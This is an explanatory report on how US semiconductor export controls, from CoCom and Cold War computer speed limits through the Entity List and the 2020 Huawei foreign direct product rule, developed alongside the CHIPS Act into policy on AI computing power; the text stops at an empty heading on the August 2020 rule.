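# US chip export controls and the CHIPS Act, and how they became policy on AI computing power

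## How advanced chips are made and what US export law can reach

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign buyer. The United States has applied them to semiconductors, or chips, since the Cold War. In October 2022 it began to use them to limit the computing power that China can obtain for artificial intelligence (AI). The CHIPS Act, which pays companies to build chip factories in the United States, had become law two months earlier. Both policies predate the public excitement over generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), which began when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The officials behind them were concerned about military rivalry with China, the security of supply and China's industrial plans. Knowing how companies make advanced chips, and which parts of that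 work US law can reach, helps explain how these policies became limits on AI.

### Compute, training and model weights

*Compute* commonly means both the computing power that AI systems use and the chips that supply it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a guide to which companies use the world's AI chips, compute is critical at every stage of AI, from development through training to everyday use.

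An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers slightly, over and over, as the model processes an enormous amount of text or other data. For the largest models, the arithmetic would take a single chip centuries, so developers divide it among thousands of chips. Each chip constantly uses results from the others, so the speed of the links between chips is nearly as important as the speed of the chips themselves. The trained weights fit in a file, and anyone who has that file can run the model, although running it for millions of people also takes a great many chips.

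The first American limits on AI chips, issued in October 2022, covered the speed of a chip's connections as well as the speed of its arithmetic. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis published that month by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explained this choice as an attempt to restrict data center chips without restricting those in video game consoles.

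### From design to data center

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed for computer graphics. The California company Nvidia designs the best known, including the A100 and the H100. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that chips designed by Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. Total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia owes its lead partly to CUDA, the software that programmers use to write for its chips. CSIS pointed out that customers who leave Nvidia have to re-solve, at their own expense, many hard programming problems that CUDA already solves for free.

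According to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), a modern flagship chip has 50 to 200 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. Engineers rely on software to design such a chip. They describe what it should do in a specialized programming language, and chip-design software (known as electronic design automation, or EDA) turns the description into standard building blocks, positions them on the silicon and runs billions of wires between them. Other programs check the timing, the power supply and whether the layout obeys the factory's rules, which number more than 25,000 for some of the newest processes. The design work takes one to two years. If the finished design fails, that adds $50 million to $100 million to the cost and six to twelve months to the schedule.

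Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA hold over 85 percent of this software market, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Siemens is German, but CSIS noted in 2022 that all three software businesses had their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States. Factories also require designs to be checked with particular programs before they accept them, so a chip designer cannot simply do without these suppliers.

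Nvidia owns no factories. Like most designers of AI chips, it hires a contract manufacturer, usually the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives TSMC 75 percent of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 6 percent for Samsung of South Korea and 5 percent for SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. For the second quarter, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5 percent, close to Counterpoint's 73 percent for the same quarter. The market research firm IDC (2026), which defines the market more broadly and includes companies that manufacture their own designs, expected TSMC's share to reach 44 percent this year. All of these figures include old and simple chips as well as new ones, so they probably understate how much designers of AI chips depend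 on TSMC.

Inside a factory called a fab, machines build the chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. They deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed and measure the result, repeating the cycle dozens of times.

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and label it in nanometers (nm), or billionths of a meter. The number once matched a measurable part of the transistor. It is now closer to a brand name, and one company's 7 nm process differs slightly from another's, but a lower number still means smaller transistors. A 7 nm chip holds more than twice as many transistors in the same area as a 14 nm chip and uses less electricity for the same work. Nodes also give a rough measure of how far one country trails another. Intel began mass production at 14 nm in 2014, while CSIS dates SMIC's to 2022, eight years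 later. TSMC first earned revenue from 2 nm chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, while orders for AI processors kept its 3 nm and 4 to 5 nm lines full.

Lithography, the printing of the pattern, is the hardest step and the main limit on how small the transistors can get. A lithography machine projects light from a patterned plate onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and light does not easily print details much finer than its wavelength. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Manufacturers can print finer details with these machines by printing a single layer in several passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and guide the light with extremely smooth mirrors. It must also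 line up every layer with the one beneath to within a few nanometers.

ASML, of the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines. It is also the largest maker of chipmaking equipment overall. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts its revenue that year at $27.5 billion, about a fifth of the $136.2 billion market. The next largest are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron, of Japan.

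The United States can influence who makes advanced chips despite the monopoly of the Dutch company ASML, because a fab needs more than lithography tools. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a paper for a research center at Georgetown University, observed that these tools have little value without the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects, and much of that equipment is American. Fabs also continue to depend on their suppliers after buying the machines. CSIS described suppliers' engineers as a constant presence in the fabs, where they give advice and repair the machines, so a government that can call them home has leverage over factories that bought their equipment years ago.

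An AI chip can process data only as fast as memory supplies it, and ordinary memory is too slow. Designers therefore surround the processor with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM chips connected to the processor by very short, very wide links. Only three companies have a measurable share of the market for it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists rounded shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50 percent for SK Hynix and 33 percent for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18 percent for the American company Micron. The Chinese company CXMT had raised its share of the DRAM market from 4 to 10 percent within a year, but it does not appear in the figures for high-bandwidth memory.

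A factory then joins the processor and memory into one component, a step called packaging. Packaging was long an unglamorous part of the business, but it has become a bottleneck for AI chips because the parts must be joined with thousands of fine connections. TSMC dominates this step too, with a method called CoWoS, and IDC reported in March 2026 that the company had raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month. Counterpoint Research found that demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply that autumn.

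The finished chips go into data centers by the tens of thousands, along with the networks that link them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, get almost all of their compute from cloud providers. A developer in one country can also rent chips located in another, which export law does not handle easily because it developed around the shipment of goods.

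### How the licensing system works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its regulations cover nearly everything of American origin, and they define exports broadly. Under these rules, an engineer who passes controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in California has exported it, unless the colleague holds a green card. The regulations do not cover published information, published software, or the results of fundamental research.

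BIS can attach a license requirement to the item, to the buyer or to the purpose.

Controls by item work through the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an export control classification number, or ECCN, that begins with a digit for the field and a letter for the kind of item. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished items and components. Numbers for chipmaking equipment begin with 3B, those for its software with 3D, and those for the related know-how with 3E. The exporter looks up the number and then the destination to see whether the export needs a license. The list builds on one that 42 countries maintain jointly through a voluntary body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the United States also adds its own entries. In October 2020 Khan found that the list covered EUV machines but neither GPUs nor chip-design software, so an American company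 could sell GPUs to most Chinese customers without a license.

End-user controls apply to particular buyers, whatever the item. The best known is the Entity List, which BIS first published in 1997 to name organizations helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened a great deal, and by 2020, according to Khan, they included the alleged theft of trade secrets from Micron by the memory maker Fujian Jinhua and the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. BIS can require a license to supply a listed organization with anything under its jurisdiction, including goods that other buyers can get without one. A listing does not forbid Americans to buy from the organization. Khan counted roughly 180 Chinese entities on the list in 2020; by July 2024 there were about 715.

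A company can get around a list of names by buying under another name. In September 2025 BIS also applied the license requirements to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended that rule in November 2025, after negotiations with China, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. An otherwise unrestricted chip may need a license if it is going into a weapon, even when the buyer is a private firm. The exporter has to know the intended use, or at least ask the buyer, whose answer may be false.

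A license requirement can allow almost free trade in an item or almost none, depending on the policy officials use to review applications. That policy can change from one year to the next while the item's entry on the control list stays the same. Officials long reviewed applications for listed items case by case, and Khan reports that most applications to sell semiconductor technology to China succeeded. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless they see a strong reason to approve. CSIS treated a license requirement with this presumption as effectively a ban, and exporters have generally had to plan on that basis.

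American goods remain under US law when a foreign owner resells them. But TSMC makes its chips mostly in Taiwan, and those chips can go from there to China without entering the United States. Under what is known as the content rule, a foreign-made product falls under US law if controlled American parts and materials make up more than a set share of its value. For chips going to China in 2020, that share was 25 percent in some cases and zero in others. Design work does not count toward the share. Khan gives the example of AMD, an American company that sends its processor designs to Taiwan for manufacture. Under the content rule, the finished chips could go on to China without a US license. The US government has since closed much of this gap by extending the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods when their makers use American technology, software or equipment.

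That extension works only because American suppliers are so hard to avoid. A choke point is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever governs them can cut off everyone else. CSIS identified four that the United States dominated in 2022: the design of AI chips, chip-design software, chipmaking equipment and the components of that equipment. The United States has less control elsewhere in the chain. EUV lithography is Dutch and most high-bandwidth memory is South Korean, so the United States must either apply its own law abroad or get its allies to agree. One company in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and Nvidia and its American customers depend on it as heavily as anyone.

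The United States has responded with two policies. Export controls keep China from getting chips and the means to make them. The CHIPS Act pays part of the cost of new chip factories in the United States so that the country relies less on Taiwan for chips.

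## Keeping rivals a few chip generations behind, from the Cold War to 2017

Chip export controls and the CHIPS Act both have Cold War precedents. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years, and in the 1980s Congress funded efforts to strengthen American chipmaking out of concern about Japan. For a long time, US export controls on China had a modest aim. American officials expected Chinese chipmakers to advance and wanted to keep them a generation or two behind.

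### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 1949 the Western allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep useful technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Its members met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. In a 2006 Congressional Research Service paper, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson took the very poor state of Soviet-bloc technology, which became clear after the bloc collapsed, as evidence that CoCom had worked. Central planning presumably explains some of that weakness too. With the Soviet Union gone, the members could not agree on which countries to restrict, and CoCom ended in 1994.

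The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in July 1996, is much looser. Each government decides for itself which goods on the shared list to license. No member can veto another's sale, and one country may sell what another has just refused to sell. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, interviewed more than 170 people and visited factories in China for *Export Controls* (2002), its audit of chip technology sales to China. It found that the United States was the only one of the 33 members at the time that was concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. Members told each other nothing about their exports of 97 percent of the electronics on the list.

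In May 1998 the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore, of New Jersey, sell the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute a machine for making compound semiconductors, which are used in missiles and satellites. The institute bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron, of Germany, and Washington could only send the German government a formal protest. At another institute, in Beijing, GAO auditors saw two gases in use that the United States had refused to supply. An official there said the gases came from Europe and Japan, but GAO did not verify this.

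### Two generations behind

In March 2001 the Commerce Department's undersecretary for export administration told GAO about an unwritten practice of using controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China's industry at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best commercial production. A generation was one process node, such as the step from 0.35 to 0.25 micron (350 to 250 nm). The limit moved as commercial production advanced, so officials could approve a machine that they would have refused a few years earlier. This approach was later called the sliding scale, and President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected it in 2022.

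In comments on a draft of GAO's audit, the Commerce, Defense and State departments all denied that such a policy existed, pointing to regulations that called for a separate judgment on each application. But Commerce wrote in the same comments that it limited certain exports to two generations behind the state of the art, and that it had several times approved better equipment for American-owned plants in China.

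In practice the government refused very little. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000 it approved 64.6 percent of license applications for chipmaking equipment and 78.3 percent of those for materials. It denied only 0.4 percent of the equipment by value. Licenses restricted what the buyer could make and for whom, but in five years American officials in China had not inspected any of this equipment to check compliance.

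The practice was failing by GAO's measure. In 1986 China's best factories made chips with features of 5 microns, compared with 1 micron in the United States, which put China seven to ten years behind. By 2001 China had reached 0.18 micron and the United States 0.13, a lag of two years or less. Much of China's improvement came from foreign companies. Five of its eight newest large plants were joint ventures with companies such as NEC and Philips, and foreign investors funded the other three, including SMIC's. The Defense Department thought GAO overstated China's progress and cited a study by the RAND Corporation. GAO replied that RAND had relied on industry data from 1997, while GAO had obtained its data directly from the manufacturers in 2001.

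The effect of such a lag on the military balance was also unclear. The F-22, then the US Air Force's newest fighter, used an Intel processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations older than the chips Chinese factories could already make. A senior Defense Department official argued that a modern chip industry would still help China with systems such as advanced radar. Other defense experts told GAO that China had trouble turning good components into reliable weapons.

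The rules continued to loosen. In June 2007 the Commerce Department introduced a program that let approved Chinese factories import equipment without a license for each purchase. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) warned that weaknesses in the program might keep the department from ensuring that the factories used the equipment as intended. SMIC joined the program in 2007 and left at its own request in 2016. Also in 2016, BIS removed an important class of etching machines from the control list. According to Khan, American companies filed only seven applications to export chipmaking equipment to China in 2018, and the government approved all of them. Sales of such equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019.

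China nevertheless fell further behind. By CSIS's dates, SMIC trailed Intel by eight years at 14 nm, far longer than the lag GAO had measured in 2001. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that access to American machines was not enough for Chinese companies to keep up as manufacturing grew harder.

### Speed limits on computers

The US government also limited the speed of the computers it let China buy, mainly because they could help develop nuclear weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson explained that a country with data from past nuclear tests can use a powerful computer to simulate explosions and develop new weapons with fewer tests or none. Computers also help with code-breaking and designing conventional weapons.

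In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. Export limits were set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1992 the Commerce Department defined high-performance computers as those exceeding 195 MTOPS, and exporting them required a license. The department raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

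In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Western Europe and Japan were in the first tier and could buy freely. Countries in the second, which included most of Latin America, needed a license for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. China was in the third tier with Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, where military buyers needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers above 7,000. The fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. The government then repeatedly raised the limits for China's tier.

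| Year of change | Limit above which a sale to China's tier needed a license |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

Ordinary computers overtook each limit soon after the government set it. By 2004 a new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 definition of a high-performance computer. In the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), officials justified 28,000 MTOPS as a realistic and enforceable level because computers that fast were already widely sold. They based this on what the government could still control, without establishing that slower machines were harmless. The last increase in the table reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, since a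 common server with 32 of them reached 190,000 MTOPS.

Members of Congress had misgivings. American investigators had found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, which had bought it from a Hong Kong distributor without an export license, and Russia had installed 16 IBM machines at a nuclear weapons laboratory. A law passed in November 1997 required exporters to give notice before shipping a fast computer to countries in the third tier, and required officials to check on it afterward. China controlled the schedule of the checks there, and by January 2002 about 700 had still not been done, some of them for computers that were no longer fast enough to need a license.

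Clustering, or linking computers so they work as one system, was a more fundamental problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers had linked readily available computers into systems of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for a single machine. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that people in China and India knew how to do this, although such a system was harder to run than to build. A Commerce Department advisory committee examined three other ways to measure a computer's speed, but none solved the problem, because a buyer could always add more machines.

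In January 2001, shortly before leaving office, President Clinton said he favored ending the controls on computers because there was no meaningful standard for them, but the 1997 law prevented this. Michael Hayden, who ran the National Security Agency from 1999, had come to a similar view. In a 2015 article, he recalled arguing that the limits were hurting the American computer industry, and that the industry's health mattered more to the agency than a lead in computer speed over any one country.

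The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which the Wassenaar members had adopted the previous December. The new measure counts how many trillion additions and multiplications a computer can perform on long numbers each second. It updated the old measure but did not address clusters, as the limits on chip connections later did in October 2022.

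### Japan and Sematech

The precedent for the CHIPS Act came from a trade dispute with Japan, an ally. In the early 1980s Japanese companies invested heavily in memory chips and sold them at prices that American competitors could not match. Intel gave up its DRAM business in 1985, and the next year Japanese companies overtook American ones in worldwide chip sales. American chipmakers accused their Japanese competitors of selling below cost. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop the practice and to open its market to foreign chips. The Reagan administration concluded that Japan was not honoring the agreement, and in April 1987 it imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods.

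The same year, a panel of Pentagon advisers warned that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. Congress responded by funding Sematech, a research consortium of 14 American companies. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the members matched it. The consortium worked on better manufacturing methods and supported American equipment makers. Federal funding ended in 1996. Members of Congress defended both Sematech and the CHIPS Act by arguing that a country should not rely on others for chips its military needs, although Sematech paid for shared research and the CHIPS Act pays for commercial factories.

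GAO found in 2002 that American equipment makers had regained market share during the 1990s and shared world leadership with Japan. It is hard to tell how much of this Sematech achieved, because the trade agreement, new South Korean competition for Japan's memory makers and the success of Intel's processors also helped American companies in those years. The effort failed in lithography. Sematech supported the American manufacturer GCA, but GCA closed in 1993, and Japan still dominated the lithography market in 2002.

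### China's chip fund and the change of view in Washington

China had long wanted to make its own chips. GAO noted in 2002 that China sought self-sufficiency for economic and security reasons, and that it attracted foreign manufacturers with free land and low taxes. China began spending far more in September 2014, when it set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) to invest in Chinese chip companies.

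In May 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, a plan for ten fields of advanced industry. It set a goal for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 percent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. American chip companies, which had tolerated a good deal in return for access to Chinese customers, now faced a plan to replace them with Chinese suppliers.

State-backed Chinese companies also tried to buy foreign technology companies. Tsinghua Unigroup proposed to pay $23 billion for Micron in 2015, but the deal did not go through. In December 2016 President Obama blocked a Chinese investor from acquiring the American business of Aixtron, the company that had sold the Hebei institute its machine in 1998. A company owned by the Big Fund was to provide part of the money.

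Military-civil fusion, China's policy of tying its civilian and military industries together, caused a different concern. President Xi Jinping raised the policy to a national strategy in 2015. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis of the October 2022 controls, described its purpose as ensuring that the Chinese military can always use the best commercial AI technology. American licensing had long depended on telling civilian buyers from military ones. A US House committee had warned in 1999 that the line between private and state-owned companies in China was blurred, and now the Chinese leadership was blurring it deliberately. It is harder to establish how far the strategy succeeded, but the intention alone made a Chinese buyer's promise of civilian use less reassuring.

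In January 2017, in the last weeks of the Obama administration, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published a report on semiconductors. The advisers warned that Chinese industrial policy, backed by more than $100 billion in state-directed money, threatened American chip companies and national security. They mainly recommended that the United States innovate faster. They also favored closer cooperation with allies on export controls and foreign investment, but advised against opposing every Chinese advance, and officials were not yet trying to stop China's chip industry from advancing.

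### The Xeon refusal

By then the government had tried to keep American chips out of some of China's most powerful computers. Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built with Intel processors, became the world's fastest known supercomputer in 2013. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to ship its Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain supercomputer projects of the Chinese company Inspur. Intel applied for one, but the department denied it.

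On February 18, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) extended the license requirement to all items under US export jurisdiction bought by China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The government stated that NUDT had used American processors to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and said it believed both machines were used for work on nuclear explosives. Sales were still formally possible, because officials were to review license applications case by case. That Intel had been refused a license became widely known in April, when the company confirmed it to reporters, including those at The Register (*US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*, 2015).

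Some accounts put these events in 2016. One is *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (Matheny, 2019), a letter to the Commerce Department from the director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown center that also published Khan's paper. According to the letter, the government stopped Intel from supplying Xeons for the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. China then used its own SW26010 processors, and less than a year and a half later TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer. But TaihuLight took first place in June 2016, so even on this account the refusal must have come by 2015.

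Matheny concluded that export controls on chips lead to import substitution, in which a country replaces goods it can no longer buy abroad with its own. According to the letter, Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Chinese processor makers gained as much, along with valuable experience. Khan likewise wrote that the ban had backfired.

However, TaihuLight is a poor example of this. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, reported that the machine was already due to receive Chinese ShenWei processors, the family that includes the SW26010, and that the American embargo probably did not affect its schedule. According to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016), the ShenWei line dates back to at least 2006, and a Chinese supercomputer used an earlier version in 2011. The supercomputing center in Wuxi, which houses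 TaihuLight, was also not among the organizations that BIS listed in 2015, and BIS did not add it until April 2021.

The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is better evidence. NUDT had planned to replace the machine's Xeon Phi chips, which assist its main processors, with Intel's next model. After the embargo, it developed its own chip, the Matrix-2000. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, reported that each Matrix-2000 performed about 2.5 trillion calculations per second, compared with 1 trillion for the Intel chip it replaced. The Intel model that NUDT could not buy performed about 3 trillion. The embargo therefore prompted import substitution, but it also delayed the upgrade. Feldman thought that with the Intel chips Tianhe-2 would probably have reached the 100-petaflop range (100 quadrillion calculations per second) well before TaihuLight appeared.

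China's success with a few state supercomputers did not produce a comparable commercial chip industry. CSIS cited a 2022 estimate that Nvidia still accounted for 95 percent of AI chip sales in China.

Allen drew a different lesson from the episode, writing in the CSIS analysis that the ban ended direct sales to the Chinese military but did nothing to stop sales through shell companies, and that NUDT went on to build new supercomputers with the latest Xeons. Some other evidence fits this account. The law firm Winston & Strawn reported that in 2019 BIS added to NUDT's entry four aliases that NUDT had used since 2015. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* noted that Inspur was not on the list. But neither the aliases nor the presence of Xeons in a Chinese supercomputer proves that any particular chip was sold through a shell company. The upgraded Tianhe-2,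 for example, kept its original Xeon processors, which Intel had sold before the ban.

The two accounts conflict somewhat, because a university that could easily buy Intel chips through intermediaries had less reason to design its own. The type of chip may explain the discrepancy. Companies worldwide buy ordinary Xeons for their servers, so a shell company's order would attract little notice. The Tianhe-2 upgrade took more than 35,000 specialized accelerators, and a Xeon Phi order of that size would have been much harder to disguise.

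Matheny advised the government to control the equipment used to make AI chips, but not the chips themselves. Allen, however, concluded that as long as China pursued military-civil fusion, the United States could keep advanced chips from the Chinese military only by ending all sales of them to China.

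## Huawei and the extension of US export law to foreign factories, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020 the Trump administration restricted exports to four Chinese technology companies: the telecommunications equipment makers ZTE and Huawei, the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, and the contract chipmaker SMIC. American officials were worried about violations of sanctions on Iran, espionage, mobile networks and the Chinese military, and said very little about AI. But to keep chips from Huawei, BIS had to find a way to regulate factories in Taiwan, and in October 2022 it applied the same method to AI chips.

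### ZTE and Fujian Jinhua

ZTE, a Shenzhen maker of phones and telephone network equipment, agreed in March 2017 to penalties of $1.19 billion for illegally shipping telecommunications equipment to Iran and North Korea and lying to investigators. The settlement included a denial order, which BIS suspended for seven years provided ZTE kept to the terms. A denial order is harsher than a place on the Entity List because it bars a company from taking part in any transaction involving goods subject to US export law, whereas suppliers can still apply for licenses to sell to a listed company.

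BIS activated the denial order against ZTE on April 15, 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), ZTE had told American officials that it was disciplining employees involved in the illegal conduct, but had paid those employees full bonuses. The department described the order as unrelated to any trade action, although the United States and China were threatening each other with tariffs at the time.

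ZTE could not make its products without components from American companies such as Qualcomm and Intel. Fortune (2018) reported that its stock ran out and it stopped its main operations less than a month after the order. On May 13, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, adding, "Too many jobs in China lost." The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) describes the new settlement that followed in June. ZTE paid another $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted a compliance team answerable to BIS for ten years.

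BIS lifted the ban in July, which had been a key demand of the Chinese government in trade talks (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Lifting a penalty for breaking a settlement had thus become something the president could offer in a negotiation. Both governments also saw how quickly losing American components could stop a large Chinese company.

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was close to mass-producing DRAM when BIS put it on the Entity List on October 30, 2018. Micron had accused it of stealing trade secrets, but the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) gave an economic reason, saying that the new factory, probably using American technology, threatened the long-term survival of companies that supplied memory chips to the US military. Lawder (2018), in *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*, reported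 that officials feared a flood of cheap chips. The argument was similar to the one for Sematech in the 1980s, but the government was now using it to hold back a foreign competitor.

BIS could list Jinhua without proving the theft, because adding a company to the Entity List requires only reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk to American security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decision. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from Jinhua's factory soon after the listing. More than five years later, a federal judge in San Francisco found Jinhua not guilty of economic espionage, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*.

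### Huawei and the limits of the content rule

Huawei was a much larger target. *Department of Commerce Announces the Addition of Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd* (2019) called it the world's largest producer of telecommunications equipment. American officials had been urging allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, then the newest generation, fearing that the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy or disrupt communications.

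The legal grounds for listing Huawei were narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which took effect on May 16, 2019, relied mainly on a criminal indictment that accused Huawei of violating US sanctions on Iran and obstructing the investigation. It also listed 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States, including the chip design company HiSilicon, because BIS expected Huawei to use them to evade the restrictions. Suppliers needed a license to send the listed companies any item subject to US export law, and BIS was to review applications with a presumption of denial.

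BIS softened the effect with a temporary general license, which allowed companies to keep existing Huawei networks running and Huawei phones secure. BIS renewed it several times, until August 2020. American companies also needed the extra time. A trade association told BIS that as many as a quarter of rural US carriers used Huawei equipment.

A more serious gap was that the listing covered only goods subject to US export law. HiSilicon designed processors for Huawei's phones and network equipment, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Whether US law applied to those processors depended mostly on the content rule.

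For most goods going to China, the threshold was 25 percent of the product's value, and only American parts and materials that would themselves need a license to be shipped there counted toward it. A $100 circuit board containing $30 worth of such parts was therefore covered.

TSMC used American machines to deposit and etch the layers of HiSilicon's chips, and HiSilicon's engineers laid out the circuits with American software. Neither the machines nor the software became part of the chips, so the chips contained almost no American parts and the American share of their value was close to zero, even though TSMC could not have made them without American technology.

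The foreign direct product rule covered some goods that the content rule missed. It had existed for decades, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020), a law firm's guide to the change. But the older version applied only when the American technology, the foreign product and the destination country all met certain conditions. It was meant for military goods, satellites and other products that BIS controlled for national security reasons, which did not include ordinary phone processors. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2020) explained that foreign manufacturers could use American equipment to make and sell most products without coming under US export controls.

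Huawei could therefore use HiSilicon designs to replace some of the American chips it had lost. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complained that Huawei had stepped up an "indigenization effort" that still depended on American technology. He said this exploited the rules, although US law did not yet cover the chips Huawei was buying.

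### A chip that HiSilicon designed and TSMC made

In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with a new version of the foreign direct product rule that applied to particular buyers. The interim rule, *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), added a footnote to the Entity List entries for Huawei and its affiliates. The new version covers any company whose entry carries the footnote, so BIS could later extend it to other companies without rewriting the rule.

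The rule works as follows for a phone processor that HiSilicon designs and TSMC makes.

HiSilicon's engineers lay out the processor in China using chip-design software from an American company such as Synopsys. The rule lists 16 control numbers for software and technology in electronics, computing and telecommunications, including some for ordinary items that seldom need a license. If the design software falls under one of these numbers, the design also comes under US law.

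HiSilicon sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC's factory uses American machines to deposit films, etch patterns and inspect the results. BIS asks whether the factory, or a "major component" of it, is a product of the listed American technology. A major component is any equipment essential to making the chip, including testing equipment. One such machine is enough to meet this test, whatever its share of the factory's cost.

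The chip falls under US law if it meets that test, Huawei or a listed affiliate designed it, and the seller knows it is going to one of them. TSMC then needs a license from BIS to ship it from Taiwan to China, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. This applies even if the chip contains no American parts and has never been in the United States.

TSMC had strong reasons to comply with the rule, even though a foreign government had issued it. The rule covered chips made with American equipment, and TSMC's factories depended on American machines, spare parts and repairs, all of which BIS could restrict. TSMC's largest customer, Apple, was also American.

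The Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018, allowed BIS to issue such rules without consulting the public first. This one took effect on May 15, 2020, the day TSMC announced plans for a factory in Arizona. TSMC and other foreign manufacturers had until September 14 to finish and ship Huawei chips already in production.

### The wider rule of August 2020

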